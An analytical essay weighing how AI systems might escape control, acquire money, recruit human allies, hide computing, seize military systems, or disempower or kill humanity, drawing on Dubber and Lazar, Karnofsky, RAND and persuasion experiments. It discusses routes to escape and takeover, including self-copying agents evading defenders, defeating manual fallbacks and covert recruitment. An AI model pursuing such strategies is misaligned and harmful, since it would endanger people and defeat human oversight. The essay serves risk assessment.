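Joshua Saxe told ChinaTalk that Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, may be the closest anyone has come to a strategic effect through hacking. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, by changing their speed while showing operators normal readings. Saxe recalls that it disabled a couple of hundred centrifuges, though a widely quoted estimate is about a thousand. Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching uranium.

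Saxe's other example is a Russian attack on Ukraine's power grid. He says it cut power to a couple of hundred thousand people for four hours, until operators switched to manual control and restored it. His description fits the attack of December 2015. He thinks the damage was limited because computer-controlled physical systems can often be operated manually too. A hacker who takes over a control room's screens can't stop an engineer from driving to a substation and closing a switch by hand.

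ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, adds that Russia has done far more damage to Ukraine's power supply with bombs than with hacking. This is good evidence that hacking has limits, because Russia has skilled hackers, a strong motive and years of practice attacking this grid. A bomb can destroy a transformer that takes a year to replace, while most hacking only switches equipment off without damaging it. Stuxnet did break machines, but its makers needed detailed knowledge of how Iran's centrifuges worked.

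Small teams of people carried out these attacks on a few targets at a time, so the attacks are weaker evidence about what thousands of AI agents could do at once.

### Many attacks at once

Saxe wonders whether somebody could now run a hundred times as many operations in parallel and combine them with a conventional military attack. He thinks this might make cyberwarfare strategically important for the first time, but he doesn't hold the view strongly.

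A large attack can do disproportionate harm if it overwhelms the people who repair the damage. Suppose a power company has 20 crews, and each crew can restore one substation an hour by hand. An attack on 20 substations cuts power at each for an hour, causing 20 substation-hours of blackout in total. An attack on 2,000 keeps the crews busy for 100 hours and causes 101,000 substation-hours of blackout. Attacking 100 times as many substations therefore does about 5,000 times as much harm. But if the 2,000 substations belonged to 100 companies with 20 crews each, they would all be working again within an hour.

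Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that agents built for cyberwarfare could cause a catastrophe without being superintelligent. They think governments will want agents that can attack electricity, fuel and water, because a threat to civilians gives them leverage over a rival. A small country might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its leadership. Governments racing each other might deploy such agents before testing them properly, and then lose control of them.

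Dubber and Lazar's main argument rests on a comparison between software and physical weapons. An armed robot that escapes control soon runs out of fuel, ammunition or spare parts, so they liken its escape to an industrial accident. A software agent could copy itself to other networks, split its model across many machines and replace any copies that defenders deleted. The defenders might never know whether they had found every copy.

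In 2025 Dubber and Lazar knew of no fully autonomous agent of this kind in use. They found AI tools that could do most of the work at every stage of a standard seven-stage model of a cyberattack except the last, in which the attacker decides what to do inside the network and does it. In the later attacks on Hugging Face and Taiwan, agents did more of this themselves, but neither attack caused physical damage.

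An invented example from Dubber and Lazar suggests how an agent could get around a manual fallback. A government tells an agent to disrupt another country's election. The agent reads the electoral commission's internal documents, learns that staff print the voter lists a week before the vote, and wipes the register and its backups eight days before. The commission could have managed with paper, but the attack leaves it with nothing to print. Ukraine's operators recovered quickly because their manual controls still worked, and a more patient attacker might have looked for a way to disable those controls. Dubber and Lazar want utilities to keep manual controls and paper records for emergencies, and say that many lack them because of the cost.

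Dubber and Lazar argue that an autonomous agent is less likely to break down when it meets something unfamiliar on a computer network than on a battlefield, because networks follow fixed rules. WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, did more than $14 billion of damage even though they couldn't adapt at all.

Those programs also show how much disruption societies can absorb. The $14 billion was about 1/6,000 of world output that year. NotPetya forced the shipping company Maersk to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. Its chairman said this took ten days, during which staff working by hand kept volumes within about 20% of normal.

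Another objection is that defenders would notice an AI model being copied because it is so large. Dubber and Lazar point to thieves who have taken hundreds of gigabytes from large companies without anyone noticing in time. However, a thief needs to stay hidden only until the copying is done, while an agent would also have to run unnoticed for weeks on someone else's expensive chips. Dubber and Lazar accept that splitting a model between distant machines would slow it down.

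More agents will help an attacker only if a shortage of skilled labour held earlier attackers back. Saxe thinks perhaps dozens of people carried out Operation Aurora, in which Chinese hackers broke into Google and other American targets. If so few were enough, the best-equipped governments may gain less from agents than countries with hardly any skilled hackers.

Dubber and Lazar make a reasonable case that such agents could cause long blackouts and perhaps many deaths. They don't try to show that an attacker could rule the people it had cut off. An AI that shut down the grid might also lose its own electricity.

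### Money

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky imagines AIs acquiring money, human allies, property where they are safe from shutdown, and finally robots and weapons. This route to power doesn't depend on blackouts. He calls the details speculative and offers them as examples of how AIs might gain power.

He expects AIs with the skills of highly paid scientists, engineers and traders to make money from financial markets and new technology. A large enough population of these AIs might have a "virtual economy" at least as big as the human one.

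The evidence is stronger for theft than for earnings on that scale. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply to RAND by the Existential Risk Observatory, suggests that an AI might hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people with the proceeds. In February 2025, human hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. That sum would run about 15,600 copies of GPT-6.2 Astra for a year at the $11 an hour its attacks cost, or pay 30,000 people $50,000 each. But it is less than 0.1% of what governments spend on their armed forces each year, and a thief still has to spend the money without anyone tracing it.

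A virtual economy as large as the human one is conjecture. Copies of one model would tend to spot the same trading opportunities, and each opportunity would become less profitable as more copies acted on it. Selling useful work could bring in far more than trading, but the income would normally go to the companies that own the AIs, so the AIs would have to divert it or persuade those companies to spend it as the AIs wished.

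### Human allies

People sometimes do risky work for employers they have never met. An American woman kept dozens of laptops running in her Arizona home so that North Korean workers could hold remote jobs at more than 300 US companies under false identities. The scheme brought in about $17 million before investigators stopped it, and in 2025 a court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison. An AI with money could presumably hire help in the same way, with the same risk of exposure.

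Karnofsky thinks AIs could use honest promises as well as payment, deception and threats. An AI might tell someone that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their helpers better. An AI that could threaten a political leader or the head of an AI company would have many more options.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI can change people's minds. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

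The human persuaders had good reason to try hard, and most groups could win prizes of up to £1,000. They included the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time. Many came back for a second experiment after practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place.

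| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, whether or not the claims were true. People were very bad at noticing false ones.

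An AI that posed as a human recruiter would have to write at a human pace and so would lose this lead. But it would still be about as persuasive as a well-coached champion debater, and it could hold thousands of conversations at once.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

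When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. A single conversation is therefore unlikely to make someone a loyal ally. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

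These experiments are only indirect evidence about recruitment. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and giving away part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice. The researchers didn't ask anyone to break the law, keep a secret or betray an employer. But a recruiter doesn't need to persuade the average person. If only one person in 100,000 would knowingly help an AI, approaching a million people would produce about ten helpers, though some of the others might report the approach.

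### Property, robots and weapons

Karnofsky points out in his essay that the authorities would find it hard to recognise an AI base that human allies had rented or bought, because it would officially belong to people. He suggests that AIs might also spread themselves over many sites, some underground, and that a fairly small space could hold a huge population of them.

Large numbers of chips would be hard to hide, even behind the companies and false names people use to hide property, because they use a lot of electricity. On Karnofsky's figures, his 317 million copies would need about 32 million chips like Nvidia's H100. At roughly a kilowatt each, including cooling, they would use about as much electricity as the United Kingdom. A hidden site with 100,000 of these chips could run about a million copies, but it would use as much electricity as a British city of 200,000 people, and the power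 company would notice. Better chips would reduce these figures. With today's chips, most of a very large population of copies would have to stay in ordinary data centres and rely on the data centres' owners not suspecting anything.

Karnofsky expects people to do much of the work of giving AIs control over robots and weapons. Companies and armies might put AIs in charge of cars, robots, drones and aircraft because doing so is useful. AIs could also help people manufacture robots that contain hidden ways for the AIs to take control.

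Armed forces already use drones with some autonomous functions. Drones under an AI's control would still need fuel, ammunition and repairs, so holding territory would also require factories and supply lines. Factories had only about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, and most were arms fixed in place. Dubber and Lazar note that nuclear-armed states have publicly signalled a shared preference for keeping AI out of launch decisions.

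An AI can also have more influence than its official limits suggest. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish the authority an organisation gives a system from the system's actual influence. A system may have more technical access than its operators intended, or it may advise the person who makes the decision. An army could require officers to approve every strike and still hand over most of the decision to an AI if the officers nearly always accept its recommendation.

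AIs might not need a large army if they could disable everyone else's. Karnofsky imagines them infiltrating computers so thoroughly that they could switch off or control most other military equipment. That would be a huge advantage against forces that rely on satellites, aircraft and digital communications. But soldiers could still fire rifles and carry messages by hand, so the AIs would also need a way to deal with them. This last step has the least evidence, because nobody has fought a war in which one side controlled the other's computers.

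### How hard it would be to kill everyone

In 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND worked with an engineer and a mathematician to examine whether AI could cause human extinction. They hypothesized that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by finding one. Vermeer describes the results in Scientific American.

| Scenario | Could it kill everyone? | Main obstacle |
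|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Probably not | People are too numerous and too widely scattered |
| Pandemic | Possibly | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | Possibly | The AI would have to organise chemical production on a huge scale and hide it |

Vermeer's team found that even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. They found that some people would probably survive ordinary global warming too, because they could move towards the poles. Only gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

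The RAND report seems more cautious about pandemics than Vermeer's article, which calls them a plausible extinction threat. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as saying that the researchers couldn't determine whether the pandemic scenario was a likely extinction risk but couldn't rule it out. They did call deliberately heating the planet a true extinction threat, though they found it unclear what AI would contribute.

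Killing nearly everyone is much easier than killing everyone. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A disaster would have to kill more than 99.99995% of eight billion people to leave fewer than 4,000. However, The Sociable quotes the report's warnings that an attacker might combine several methods and that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

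According to Vermeer, an AI would need all four of the following to cause extinction:

- the aim of causing it
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people.

He thinks someone could plausibly build an AI that met all four conditions, perhaps without intending to, but that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

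The Existential Risk Observatory objects that the study covers only three methods and that a superintelligence might find others. This is a fair criticism of any list that people draw up. But an unfamiliar method would still have to reach people in remote villages, submarines and polar research stations, so the scattering of humanity remains an obstacle.

### Controlling people without killing them all

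The Observatory's more important objection is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants.

The comparison makes conquest look too easy, because a German army was already fighting inside the country and could carry out further threats. AIs would need a comparable threat, and nuclear weapons are one possible source. According to the Observatory, the RAND report treats two routes to their use as serious risks: an AI deceiving the people who control them, and an AI gaining unauthorised control of the systems. Nuclear weapons may not be able to kill everyone, but somebody who controlled them could still force governments to obey.

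Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that each outcome needs its own argument. Evidence that AI could disrupt the world doesn't show that civilisation would collapse, and a collapse wouldn't necessarily lead to extinction. They add that disempowerment needn't begin with a disaster, since people might hand over power gradually until they had no practical way to take it back.

But disempowerment has to be permanent, and this is hard to establish. The German occupation of the Netherlands lasted only five years because foreign armies ended it. If AIs ruled the whole world, there would be no foreign army to help, though people could still rebel or find a weakness. Even a small yearly chance of regaining control would add up over centuries, as small yearly risks do for human oversight of AI. To rule permanently, AIs would have to keep reducing that chance, perhaps by becoming more powerful while people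 became weaker.

### Whether AIs could manage without people

AIs need constant electricity, and people currently supply it. People extract and deliver fuel, repair power lines, and make the chips and spare parts. The Sociable quotes the RAND report's judgement that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down".

Electricity would fail long before the chips did. Many power stations would stop within days or weeks without fuel deliveries and staff, and the grid would probably fail with them. Chips can last for years. If 5% of them broke each year and nobody made any more, 60% would still work after ten years and 8% after fifty.

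A small number of AIs might survive on solar power. A large rooftop array with a peak output of 10 kilowatts produces an average of perhaps 1.5 kilowatts. With batteries for the night, that is enough to run about one advanced AI chip with its cooling and supporting equipment. If the AIs had suitable robots, the robots could collect chips and panels from abandoned buildings and repair one another. The AIs would then have decades to restart industry, and they could make chips by simpler, slower methods than today's factories use.

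This is possible in principle, but it requires robots that can do a very wide range of skilled work in a ruined world. Even highly automated factories depend on people for repairs and supplies. If AIs began with 10,000 robots able to build more of themselves, and the number doubled every year, reaching a billion would take about 17 years. If it doubled every six months, it would take about eight. Those robots would also have to run the mines, refineries and factories that supply their parts, or the doubling would stop.

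AIs that wanted to survive would therefore have a strong reason not to kill everyone until machines could do the work people do. Their need for human labour is much less of an obstacle to disempowering people, because the workers would still be there. The AIs could pay them, threaten them or give them orders through human managers. Most people might go on doing the same jobs, and many wouldn't need to know that AIs were in charge.

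Human workers would still have some power over the AIs as long as the AIs needed them. In September 1944, about 30,000 Dutch railway workers went on strike against the German occupiers. The Germans used their own staff to run the trains they needed. They also blocked food shipments for several weeks, which contributed to a famine that killed about 20,000 people. A strike against AIs could be much more effective if the AIs had no one to replace the strikers, but the AIs could also retaliate if they controlled the food supply.

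People may come to depend on AI as well, which would make it harder to shut down. For now, people can manage without AI far more easily than AI can manage without people. That advantage will shrink as companies automate power stations, factories and transport, and AIs that had already taken control could order people to finish the automation. The AIs' dependence on human industry would then only delay human extinction.
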